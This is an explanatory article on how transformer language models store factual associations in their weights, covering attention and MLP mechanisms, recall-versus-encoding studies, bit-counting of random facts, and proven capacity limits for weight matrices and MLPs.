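# How much transformers can memorise: associative memory, factual recall and the difficulty of finding what was stored

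## What does it mean to say that a transformer has stored a fact?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts its parameters (also called weights), which number in the millions or billions, until those probabilities fit a large body of text. In the process, the model learns facts. Given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". The prompt does not contain the answer and the model has no database to consult, so the answer has to come from the weights.

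Much of the research on how transformers store facts treats a weight matrix, or a whole block of the network, as an associative memory, which is a map that returns a stored value when it receives the matching key. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to small transformers, writing each matrix as a sum of products of key and value vectors.

### The parts of a transformer

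A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers, called an embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many memory experiments still use, $d$ is 768.

The model keeps a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, at every position in the text. In the simplest design, this sum starts as the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Each of the model's $L$ layers (12 in small GPT-2) then adds to the sum twice, once through its attention heads and once through its MLP.

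An attention head moves information between positions. It has four matrices, named query, key, value and output. To update position $t$, the head multiplies the vector there by the query matrix, and multiplies the vector at each position up to $t$ by the key matrix. The dot product of the two results is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the vectors at those positions by the value matrix, averages them with these weights, and sends the average through the output matrix into the residual stream. All of this happens in a small space of $d_h$ dimensions, 64 in GPT-2. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the matrices in pairs, which is easier to think about: the key-query matrix determines which positions get weight, and the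 output-value matrix determines what the head copies from them. (The "key" of an attention head is a vector computed from a token in the prompt. From here on, "key" on its own means the thing by which one looks up a stored value.)

The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It has $m$ neurons, and for an input vector $x$ it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\, v_i .$$

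Neuron $i$ compares $x$ with its input vector $w_i$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$ (for instance, one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds its output vector $v_i$, scaled by the value of $\sigma$. This is much like a lookup table, with the $w_i$ as patterns to match and the $v_i$ as contents. In the standard design, which has $H$ heads with $Hd_h = d$ and an MLP of width $m = 4d$, a layer has $4d^2$ attention parameters and $8d^2$ MLP parameters. For small GPT-2, these are about 2.4 million and 4.7 million per layer.

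The unembedding follows the last layer and holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, but most of the theory takes the model's answer to be the token with the highest score. Since the residual stream is a sum, the score of "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP, if we ignore layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply along the way. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed directly.

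### One query, step by step

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer predicts the next token at the last position, where the residual stream starts out as the embedding of "is". That embedding contains no information about France or capitals.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) describes a one-layer transformer that can solve the problem. Its attention heads put nearly all their weight on "France" and "capital" and copy both embeddings to the last position, where the two add up to a single $d$-dimensional vector. The MLP maps this sum to a vector close to the one for "Paris", and the unembedding then gives "Paris" the highest score.

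The nonlinearity of the MLP matters here because a plain matrix $W$ applied to the sum returns $W e_{\text{France}} + W e_{\text{capital}}$, so "France" contributes the same thing whatever the relation. As Bietti and colleagues note, such a map cannot send a pair of inputs to a new output specific to that pair. One workaround, which Nichani and colleagues also use, is to let "France" raise the scores of all answers about France and "capital" raise the scores of all capitals. Paris then scores highest because both inputs raise its score, while only one raises the score of Rome or the French president.

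Large trained models seem to do something messier. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions in pretrained models and observed how the predictions changed. It found that early MLPs first add many attributes of the subject, here "France", to the subject's position. Information about the relation then reaches the last position, and finally the attribute is extracted from the subject's position, typically by attention heads.

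Some heads behave much like the "capital" half of the two-push scheme. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which read mainly from the relation word and raise the scores of many answers of the right type whatever the subject, though preliminary results suggest that this holds less well in larger models. Because these heads raise many capitals at once, wrong capitals tend to appear among the model's top few candidates. The division of work between heads and MLPs is still open to interpretation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) summarises the earlier research as showing that attention carries the subject and MLPs do the lookup, which gives the heads a smaller role than *Dissecting Recall* did.

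### Facts and associations

Here, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (France, capital, Paris). An association is a stored pair of a key and the value to return for it. A fact becomes an association when the subject and relation together are the key and the answer is the value. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations there are $N = SR$ keys. Nichani and colleagues assume that each key has exactly one answer, which excludes prompts like "A city in France is".

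The test counts a fact as stored if the correct answer, such as "Paris", scores higher than every other candidate, by any margin. The memory can hold far more facts under this lenient test than if it had to return the exact vector for each answer.

Associations are also directional, so a model can have the one from France to Paris without having the one from Paris to France.

### Holding, producing and copying

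A correct answer can also come from the prompt. Suppose a text states that the capital of Norvania, an invented country, is Vesk, and a few lines later reads "The capital of Norvania is". A transformer can complete this correctly with nothing about Norvania in its weights. The best-understood mechanism for this kind of copying is the induction head, a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies the identity of each token to the next position. The later head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

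Bietti and colleagues built a task that requires a model to use both its weights and the prompt. Their sequences followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare, which a model can store in its weights, except that certain trigger letters were each followed by a letter chosen anew for each sequence. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted the following letter with over 99% accuracy once the pair had appeared earlier in the sequence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer. Predictions based on the prompt don't measure a model's capacity for facts, so a test of stored memory has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

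Even then, a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing, since the model may have stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these two cases by testing 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually produced the answer when given the original passage up to the answer. They counted it as known if the model usually answered each of four questions about it, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. When the models generated reasoning before answering, failures fell to 11–12%.

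Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which count a fact as "encoded" if the model succeeds on one of two tasks but as "known" only if it succeeds on four out of four. Some facts would therefore fall between the two even if access were equally hard in both settings. Calderon and colleagues also worked from behaviour alone, so a fact could be counted as stored because the passage made the answer guessable, although they screened for this. However, models that did worse at producing answers to reverse questions were no worse at picking the right answer from a list, and this result is harder to explain away.

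*Inside-Out* (2025) compared ranking candidate answers by a model's internal state with ranking them by its outputs alone. Across three models, the internal method revealed more knowledge, by an average relative margin of 40%. We therefore need separate tests for whether a model holds an association and whether it gives the answer when asked.

### Reciting a text and recalling a fact

Memorisation often means reproducing training text word for word, which a model may be able to do without being able to use the facts in that text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that this kind of memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the length of the prompt.

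Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorise text almost perfectly and still fail to answer most questions about it. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person. The models learned to predict the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people and asked about the other half. Accuracy was 9.7%, but it rose to 96.6% when each person instead had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences shuffled.

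Allen-Zhu and Li fitted a simple classifier to the model's hidden vectors to see at what point in a biography the employer became predictable. With a single biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In terms of keys and values, the model had stored the employer under a key made up of the preceding text, and a question that supplies only the person's name does not contain that key. With the varied biographies, the employer was predictable almost as soon as the person's name had appeared. The exception in the single-biography model was birth date, which always came straight after the name. The model answered 33% of the new questions about it correctly.

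### Why random facts, and how to count them

Real facts are a poor test of memory because a model can often work them out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that states the value of $2^{100}$. A model that later produces the number may have stored it or calculated it. A model can also partly infer many facts about the world, since a surname is a clue to a person's country and a country is a clue to their language.

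Random facts remove the problem. If an experimenter draws each answer uniformly and independently of everything else, a model that has not stored the answer for a key can only guess it, and the experimenter can calculate how often guessing succeeds.

Randomness also gives the facts an exact size. Take $N$ keys, each with one of $M$ equally likely answers. There are $M^N$ possible ways to fill in the table, so picking out the right one takes

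$$\log_2 (M^N) = N \log_2 M \text{ bits.}$$

A set of 1,000 random facts with 256 possible answers each contains 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 bits. A model that has stored none of them would guess about four correctly. A model that reliably gets them all right must hold at least 8,000 bits about them, whatever the mechanism. Nichani and colleagues prove a version of this bound that also covers memories too small to hold every fact. If a memory has room for only 4,000 bits and each fact is equally likely to be queried, the average error, measured in bits, cannot fall much below 4, compared with 8 for pure guessing.

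Counting bits also measures partial knowledge. Suppose a model has narrowed every answer down to two candidates and gives each a probability of one half. It answers only about 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly, but it needs just one more bit per fact, so it holds 7,000 of the 8,000 bits. Morris and colleagues measure memorisation on this principle, using the probability a model assigns to the data.

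The number of bits a model has to store depends on what is counted. The larger biography experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) use 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, which comes to about 46.6 bits per person. The place of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. The model also has to store which people exist, and by Allen-Zhu and Li's formula this adds roughly 10.6 bits per person for 100,000 people drawn from 160 million possible names. If the experimenter supplies the keys (here, the names), as in the simplest theoretical models, the model doesn't have to store them, and only $N \log_2 M$ bits are left.

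If we measure facts in bits, we can ask how many fit into a network with a given number of parameters, and what kind of test would show that they are there. We can also ask whether anyone can identify the particular weights that hold a given fact, which has so far been harder to answer.

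## How can a weight matrix hold pairs of keys and values?

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. To store one association between a key vector $u$ and a value vector $v$, we can set $W = v u^\top$. This matrix is the outer product of the two vectors: its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number in $v$ times the $b$-th number in $u$. Multiplying it by an input $x$ gives

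$$(v u^\top)\, x = v\,(u \cdot x),$$

which is the value vector scaled by the dot product, or overlap, of the key and the input. If the input is the key itself and has length one, the result is exactly $v$. If the input is at right angles to the key, the result is zero.

To store more associations, we add up their outer products:

$$W = \sum_{(i,j)} v_j u_i^\top ,$$

where the sum runs over the stored pairs of a key $i$ and its answer $j$. Looking up key $i$ then gives

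$$W u_i = v_j\,(u_i \cdot u_i) + \sum_{(k,l) \neq (i,j)} v_l\,(u_k \cdot u_i).$$

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, call the first term the signal and the second the noise. The noise is interference from the other stored pairs. If the keys are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), every overlap in the second term is zero and $W u_i = v_j$.

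In the simplest case, each key is a coordinate axis, such as $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and $W$ is a lookup table with one value in each column. If we rotate the keys, the memory works just as well, but each value is spread over the whole matrix, so no entry of $W$ belongs to "France" alone.

### Nearly orthogonal keys

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ orthonormal vectors. Small GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so its embeddings cannot all be orthogonal. Some of the theory, including *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), assumes orthogonal embeddings anyway because they simplify the mathematics.

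Random vectors are nearly orthonormal when their dimension $d$ is large. If we fill each vector with $d$ random numbers of mean 0 and variance $1/d$, its length will be close to one. The overlap of two such vectors is a sum of $d$ products, each about $1/d$ in size and as likely to be negative as positive. The products mostly cancel, leaving a sum with a typical size of $\sqrt{d} \times 1/d = 1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.036 for $d = 768$. Bietti and colleagues relied on this property when they froze the embeddings of a small transformer at their random initial values and treated its weight matrices as associative memories.

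If we accept small overlaps, the number of nearly orthogonal vectors that fit into $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$, as Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. This doesn't mean that one matrix can store exponentially many associations between random vectors, because the small interference from each stored pair adds up. Zhong and colleagues calculate that for $N$ random key-value pairs, the squared length of the noise is about $N/d$ times that of the signal. With as many associations as dimensions, the noise is about as long as the value we wanted.

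Embeddings in a trained model are not random, and the keys of related facts may overlap more than random keys. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, however, cites several studies of real models as evidence that near-orthogonality occurs in practice. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) summarises an analysis of a single memory matrix in which interference depended on how the embeddings correlated and how often each token occurred. The $1/\sqrt{d}$ estimate is therefore best treated as a baseline for keys with no structure.

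### Reproducing a pattern and ranking an answer

These memories are much older than transformers. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described a binary version in 1969, and in 1972 Kohonen defined the "correlation matrix memory", which is the sum of outer products above. In Hopfield's 1982 network, the key and the value are the same pattern. The network starts from a damaged copy and updates it repeatedly until it settles on a stored pattern. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) gives the classical limit for this network as about $0.14d$ patterns, or about 107 for $d = 768$.

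Modern Hopfield networks can store exponentially many patterns. They pass each overlap through a steep function, such as a high power or an exponential, so an exact match counts for far more than many weak overlaps. Squaring alone leaves an overlap of 1 unchanged and turns 0.036 into 0.0013. The softmax in an attention head works similarly, but the patterns it searches come from the prompt, so this capacity doesn't measure what the weights hold.

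The more important difference for factual recall is that Hopfield's network has to reproduce a pattern, whereas a language model only has to rank the right token first. Nichani and colleagues say this is why a matrix can store far more associations than a Hopfield network of the same dimension.

Ranking the right answer first is much easier than reproducing its vector. Suppose we store 5,000 random associations, each with a different answer, in a matrix with $d = 768$. The noise in the output is about $\sqrt{5000/768} \approx 2.6$ times as long as the correct value vector, so the output is useless as a copy of that vector. But the noise points in a more or less random direction, so its overlap with any one candidate is only about $2.6 \times 1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.09$. The right answer therefore scores about 1, while the wrong answers' scores scatter around zero, and even the highest of those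 4,999 scores is usually only about 0.4. In general, the spread of the wrong scores is about $\sqrt{N}/d$ for $N$ associations. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this spread to explain how many associations a matrix can hold under this rule.

### Two examples in the plane

A two-dimensional example is small enough to check by hand. It has three keys of length one at 120 degrees to each other, and the same three vectors are the values. Any two of them have an overlap of $-0.5$, so they are far from orthogonal. The memory is a 2×2 matrix, which has four numbers.

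We assign each key a different value and add up the three outer products. When we look up a key, the right answer gets 1 from its own pair and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ from each of the other two, so it scores 1.5. A wrong answer gets $-0.5$ from the pair we are looking up, $-0.5$ from its own pair, and 0.25 from the remaining pair, so it scores $-0.75$. These scores are the same for all six possible assignments, so the matrix can store any of them. Interference from the other two pairs helps here, because it raises the right answer's score and lowers the scores of the wrong ones.

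The answers have to be different. The three keys add up to zero, so any matrix's outputs for them also add up to zero. If all three keys had the same answer, its lead over another candidate would have to be positive for each key, but the three leads would add up to zero, which is impossible. Nichani and colleagues' theorem about matrices also requires a different answer for each key.

Now take four keys at 90 degrees, called East, North, West and South, again with the same vectors as values. Suppose we want to swap two neighbours and leave the other two alone:

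| Key | Answer we want |
|---|---|
| East | North |
| North | East |
| West | West |
| South | South |

No matrix can do this. The key West is minus the key East, so $W$ returns opposite outputs for them. If North scores highest for East, then for West all the scores change sign, so North scores lowest and its opposite, South, scores highest, but we wanted West. This is true for any $W$, so more training or a better optimiser would not help.

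A matrix can only store assignments that send opposite keys to opposite answers, which leaves 8 of the 24 one-to-one assignments. For those 8, the sum of outer products works perfectly. Whether an assignment can be stored depends on how the vectors are arranged, not on the number of parameters, which is four in every case. A model that could also train its embeddings could get around this limit by swapping the value vectors of North and East. The matrix would then only have to return each key unchanged.

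An MLP can store any of the 24 assignments without changing the embeddings. It can do this with four neurons, one for each key, and a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has its key as the input vector and the desired answer as the output vector. For the key West, the West neuron computes 1, the North and South neurons compute 0, and the East neuron computes $-1$, which becomes 0, so the MLP outputs only the value assigned to West. This MLP has 16 parameters and the matrix had four, but for some of the assignments no 2×2 matrix works.

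### How gradient descent writes the memory

So far we have put the outer products into the matrix by hand. Bietti and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces a matrix of the same general form if the embeddings stay fixed and training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. For one key, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

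The derivation is short, and *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) goes through it line by line. Candidate $l$ has the score $s_l = v_l^\top W u_i$, and the gradient of this score with respect to $W$ is the outer product $v_l u_i^\top$. The loss for key $i$ with right answer $j$ is

$$-s_j + \log \sum_l e^{s_l}.$$

The first part contributes $-v_j u_i^\top$ to the gradient. The second part contributes $v_l u_i^\top$ for every candidate $l$, weighted by the probability $\hat p(l \mid i)$ that the model currently gives it. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step with step size $\eta$ changes the matrix by

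$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_i q_i \Big( v_j - \sum_l \hat p(l \mid i)\, v_l \Big) u_i^\top ,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the training data that asks about key $i$.

The term with $v_j$ writes the correct association into the matrix, and the other terms subtract the model's current predictions for that key. With four candidates and a matrix that starts at zero, each candidate has a probability of 0.25. The first step adds the right outer product with a weight of 0.75 and subtracts each wrong one with a weight of 0.25 (both multiplied by $\eta q_i$). Once the right answer has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the weights are only 0.03 and 0.01, so the updates for that key are small. If a key has several possible answers, as when different letters follow the same letter in Shakespeare, the weight for each answer is its frequency in the data minus the model's probability for it.

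After any number of training steps, the matrix is a multiple of its random starting matrix plus a weighted sum of outer products. The random part matters little in high dimensions because it adds only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to any score.

If there are fewer keys than dimensions, as with the 65 characters and 128 dimensions in the experiments by Bietti and colleagues, only some matrices can be expressed as a weighted sum of outer products of keys and values. But once the keys and the values each span all $d$ dimensions, every $d \times d$ matrix can be expressed as such a sum, usually in many different ways, so the form of the matrix is no evidence that it stores anything. The useful part of this lemma is the rule for the weights, which determines what each training example writes to the matrix and erases from it.

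Gradient descent writes common facts more strongly than rare ones because of the factor $q_i$. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) studied facts whose frequencies fall off steeply, as word frequencies do, in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*. They proved that one step of gradient descent stores fewer than about $\sqrt{d}$ of the most common facts. One step of Muon, an optimiser that gives the different directions in the gradient matrix roughly equal strength, stores more than $d$ of them. Muon's advantage is mainly early in training. Under a simplified version of the updates, both methods later approach the same limit at similar speeds.

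A fully trained matrix also differs from the plain sum of outer products. In the plain sum, the scores of the right answers vary widely, so some are much higher than they need to be while others fall below the score of a wrong answer. Giorlandino and colleagues found that training a matrix near its capacity leaves the wrong scores much as they were and moves nearly all the right ones to just above the highest wrong score. A matrix trained this way can store more associations than the plain sum.

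### Sums of keys

The input to a weight matrix in a transformer is rarely a single key. It comes from the residual stream, which is a sum of many vectors, and a linear memory handles each part of that sum separately, as the example of "France" and "capital" showed. This is useful when one part is irrelevant. Bietti and colleagues consider an input that is the sum of a token's embedding and a random position vector, where the answer depends only on the token. The first gradient step pairs each answer with the average input for that answer, minus the average of all inputs. Every position is equally likely whatever the answer, so the position vectors contribute equally to both averages and cancel. Given unlimited data and nearly orthogonal embeddings, a single step is enough for the matrix to identify the token regardless of its position.

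The same property is a problem when the answer depends on a combination of keys. The workaround of letting each key raise the scores of suitable answers doesn't always help. Consider whether Turkey and Ireland belong to NATO and to the EU:

| | NATO | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | yes | no |
| Ireland | no | yes |

Suppose the input is the sum of the country's embedding and the organisation's. Each of the four words then adds a fixed amount to the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". For the two "yes" facts, Turkey plus NATO and Ireland plus EU must each be positive, so the sum of all four contributions must be positive. For the two "no" facts, Turkey plus EU and Ireland plus NATO must each be negative, so the same sum must be negative. No matrix can therefore get all four facts right, however many dimensions it has.

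An MLP can, because a neuron can respond to a combination. If the four embeddings are orthonormal, take a neuron with the input vector

$$w = u_{\text{Turkey}} + u_{\text{NATO}} - u_{\text{Ireland}} - u_{\text{EU}} .$$

Its dot product with the input is 2 for Turkey and NATO, 0 for Turkey and the EU, 0 for Ireland and NATO, and $-2$ for Ireland and the EU. After negative numbers are set to zero, the neuron is active only for Turkey and NATO, so its output vector can be the one for "yes". Three more neurons of the same kind handle the other three pairs.

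An MLP doesn't need a separate neuron for each fact, though. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the neurons have random input vectors, and each output vector is a weighted sum over all the stored associations. Every neuron holds a little of every fact, and only the sum of their outputs gives the right answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes another arrangement, where the learned embedding of a subject already contains the sum of the answers for all its relations, and the MLP only selects the answer for the relation in the prompt.

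## How many associations fit in one matrix or one MLP?

If the keys are orthonormal, as they are when each token has its own coordinate (a one-hot embedding), a $d \times d$ matrix can store at most $d$ associations. The associations don't interfere with each other, but most of the matrix's capacity is unused. With $d = 64$, the matrix has 4,096 parameters and stores 64 associations. If there are 64 possible answers, each association holds 6 bits, so the matrix stores 384 bits, or about 0.09 bits per parameter.

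With random keys, a matrix can store more than $d$ associations. How many fit depends on how large the interference can get before a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

### An estimate for random embeddings

Suppose we store $N$ random keys as a plain sum of outer products, with a different answer for each key, chosen from $M$ candidates. As before, the right answer to a key scores about 1. The score of a wrong answer is a sum of about $N$ terms with random signs, each about $1/d$ in size, so its variance is about $N/d^2$ and its typical size is about $\sqrt{N}/d$.

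The right answer has to beat the highest of these wrong scores, which is well above the typical one. The largest of $M$ normally distributed numbers is about $\sqrt{2 \log M}$ times their typical size (with natural logarithms, here and below). The right answer therefore comes first if

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{d}\,\sqrt{2 \log M} < 1, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad N < \frac{d^2}{2 \log M} .$$

With as many candidates as keys, this gives about 350 associations instead of 64 when $d = 64$, and about 28,700 instead of 768 when $d = 768$.

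This is only a heuristic. It treats the wrong scores as independent, ignores variation in the right score, and uses a formula for the maximum that is a bit too high unless $M$ is very large.

Nichani and colleagues proved that the factor $d^2$ is correct up to logarithms, assuming that the embeddings are independent random points on the unit sphere and that no two keys share an answer. Under these assumptions, the plain sum of outer products stores all $N$ associations with high probability if $d^2$ is larger than $N$ times some power of $\log N$.

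The result still holds when the parameters have limited precision. In the construction, every right answer scores at least $1/2$ higher than every wrong one. Rounding each entry of the matrix to the nearest multiple of some $\varepsilon$ changes any score by at most $d\varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(8d)$, the right answers still score more than $1/4$ higher. The entries lie between $-N$ and $N$, so the number of bits per entry only has to grow like $\log d$.

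### The exact limit for a matrix

Two groups worked out the exact limit in 2026. Both assumed Gaussian random embeddings and a different answer for each key, and measured how full a matrix is by its load, $N \log N / d^2$.

Giorlandino and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which each key has its own independent set of wrong answers. For a fixed matrix, the right answer ranks first for any one key with probability $1/N$, and for all keys with probability $(1/N)^N = e^{-N \log N}$. Since the matrix has $d^2$ adjustable numbers, this suggests that the limit lies at a constant value of the load, $N \log N / d^2$. A method from statistical physics gave a constant of $1/2$, which they later proved for the simplified problem. Barnfield and colleagues proved it for the original problem. As $d$ grows, some matrix almost certainly stores every association if the load stays below $1/2$, and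 almost certainly no matrix does if it stays above $1/2$. This is the same limit as in the heuristic estimate with $M = N$.

The plain sum of outer products doesn't reach this limit. It can store every association only up to a load of $1/8$, because the right answers' scores vary as much as the wrong answers' scores. For a typical key the right score is close to 1 and the estimate works, but with many keys, some will have an unusually low right score. The difference between the right score and a given wrong score has a mean of about 1 and a variance of about $2N/d^2$, so the wrong answer scores higher with a probability of roughly $e^{-d^2/(4N)}$. There are about $N^2$ pairs of right and wrong answers, so the expected number of pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher is about $N^2 e^{-d^2/(4N)}$, which becomes small only once $d^2$ exceeds $8N \log N$.

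In numbers, the limiting formulas give:

| | $d = 64$ | $d = 768$ |
|---|---|---|
| Orthonormal keys | 64 | 768 |
| Plain sum, random keys | about 110 | about 8,200 |
| Best matrix, random keys | about 350 | about 28,700 |

To show that a better matrix exists, Barnfield and colleagues built one. They set aside a small share of the dimensions and stored all the associations as a plain sum in the rest. They then looked up every key and found those whose correct answer scored below a wrong one or only slightly above it. For these keys alone, they added a second set of outer products in the reserved dimensions, each weighted by how far the correct answer's score fell short. Only a small fraction of the keys need this correction, so the reserved dimensions hold few associations and add little interference. A trained matrix reaches a similar result when it raises nearly all the correct answers'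 scores to just above the highest wrong score.

The proof that no matrix $W$ works above the limit uses the same idea as the example of Turkey, Ireland, NATO and the EU. For each key $i$ with right answer $j$ and each wrong answer $l$, the number $(v_j - v_l) \cdot W u_i$ has to be positive. If there are positive weights that make the weighted sum of these numbers zero for every $W$, then no $W$ can make them all positive. Barnfield and colleagues proved that such weights almost certainly exist once the load is above $1/2$.

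These formulas describe very large matrices, and real ones approach them slowly. Both groups found that trained matrices of moderate size store more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that a more accurate limit is

$$d^2 = N\,(2 \log N - 3 \log\log N),$$

with an error that is small compared with $N \log\log N$. They tested this by training matrices of seven different sizes. The results implied a coefficient of $-2.97$ for the correction, where the conjecture has $-3$. For $d = 64$, the corrected formula gives about 570 associations instead of 350, although at this size the neglected terms could matter too.

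Real embeddings are not random points on a sphere, but some of the differences don't affect the storage limit. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the limit is the same for Gaussian embeddings stretched along some directions, because the matrix can undo the stretching. This doesn't cover clustered embeddings, where the keys of related facts lie close together.

A low-rank matrix, meaning one that passes its input through fewer than $d$ dimensions, stores less than a full-rank one. The output-value matrix of an attention head has low rank because everything it copies goes through $d_h$ dimensions. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, a matrix of rank $d/4$ reaches a load of about 0.31, compared with 0.50 at full rank, but it has only half as many parameters, so it stores more per parameter. For rank 64 and $d = 768$, the dimensions of one head in small GPT-2, their formula gives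 a load of about 0.13, or roughly 8,700 associations. They proved that matrices that reach these loads exist, but their proof that no matrix does better covers only the simplified problem.

### If the right answer only has to be near the top

The logarithm in these limits comes from requiring the right answer to score higher than every other candidate. Barnfield and colleagues also studied the case where it only has to be among the top candidates. This could be enough for a matrix in the middle of a network, where later layers can narrow down the choice.

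They took the $k$ highest wrong scores for each key, where $k$ is a fixed fraction $r$ of all wrong answers, and required the right score to exceed their average. A right answer that passes this test is always among the top $k$. The limit then involves $N/d^2$ with no logarithm of $N$. It is

$$\frac{N}{d^2} = \frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa) + \kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-r)\big)}{r},$$

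where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Below this limit, a matrix can pass the test for all but a vanishing fraction of the keys.

For $d = 768$, the formula gives 28,700 associations if the right answer has to come first, about 73,000 if it has to be in the top 1%, and about 145,000 if it has to be in the top 10%. But the top 1% of 73,000 candidates is still 730 answers, so a model could not use such a matrix to produce its final output.

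If $r$ is very small, the limit is close to $1/(2 \log(1/r))$, so it falls as the list gets shorter. If we set $r = 1/N$, so that the list has only one place, we get back $N \log N / d^2 = 1/2$. The proof doesn't cover this case, though, because it keeps $r$ fixed as $N$ grows.

### When many keys share an answer

All the limits so far assume that each key has a different answer, but facts often share an answer. For example, hundreds of countries and territories lie on only seven continents. A matrix is much worse at storing associations that share answers.

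Sharing answers between many keys increases the interference. Suppose $N$ keys share $M$ answers equally. A wrong answer then belongs to $N/M$ other keys, and each of their outer products contains that answer's vector, whose overlap with itself is 1. These terms are therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ instead of $1/d$. Together they have a variance of about $N/(Md)$, which is much larger than $N/d^2$ if there are far fewer answers than dimensions. With 32 answers and $d = 768$, the same rough estimate as before gives only about 3,400 associations.

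A better matrix can't avoid the problem. If there are just two answers, "yes" and "no", the model's choice depends only on the difference between their scores, which is

$$(v_{\text{yes}} - v_{\text{no}}) \cdot W u_i = \big(W^\top (v_{\text{yes}} - v_{\text{no}})\big) \cdot u_i .$$

The expression in brackets is a single vector with $d$ numbers, so the rest of the matrix has no effect. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a vector like this can sort about $2d$ random keys into two arbitrary groups. A matrix with 590,000 parameters can therefore store only about 1,500 random yes-or-no facts. Nichani and colleagues note that without their assumption about different answers, the capacity may be as low as $d$.

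### MLPs

Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP of width $m$ can store about $md$ associations, again up to logarithmic factors, even when different inputs share the same answer. The MLP has $2md$ parameters, so its capacity is also roughly proportional to its size.

The construction starts with random input vectors $w_r$ for the $m$ neurons. The output vector of neuron $r$, which we can call $o_r$ to distinguish it from the stored values, is

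$$o_r = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{(a,b)} h_k(w_r \cdot u_a)\, v_b ,$$

where the sum runs over all stored pairs of a key $a$ and its answer $b$. The function $h_k$ is a Hermite polynomial of degree $k$. The first ones are $t$ and, apart from a constant factor, $t^2 - 1$. These polynomials have a useful property. If $w$ is a random Gaussian vector and $u$ and $u'$ have length one, the average of $h_k(w \cdot u)\, h_k(w \cdot u')$ is $(u \cdot u')^k$, and the average is zero if the two polynomials have different degrees.

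When we look up key $i$, neuron $r$ computes $\sigma(w_r \cdot u_i)$. We can write $\sigma$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials with coefficients $c_0, c_1, c_2$ and so on. Adding up the outputs of many neurons works like taking an average, so only the term of degree $k$ survives:

$$\text{MLP}(u_i) \approx c_k \sum_{(a,b)} (u_a \cdot u_i)^k\, v_b .$$

This is the sum of outer products again, except that each overlap between keys is raised to the power $k$, as in some modern Hopfield networks. With a large enough $k$, interference between the keys nearly disappears. The remaining error comes from averaging over only $m$ neurons, and its variance is proportional to $N/(md)$. Nichani and colleagues got the full result with a version of this construction that also slightly changes the input vectors.

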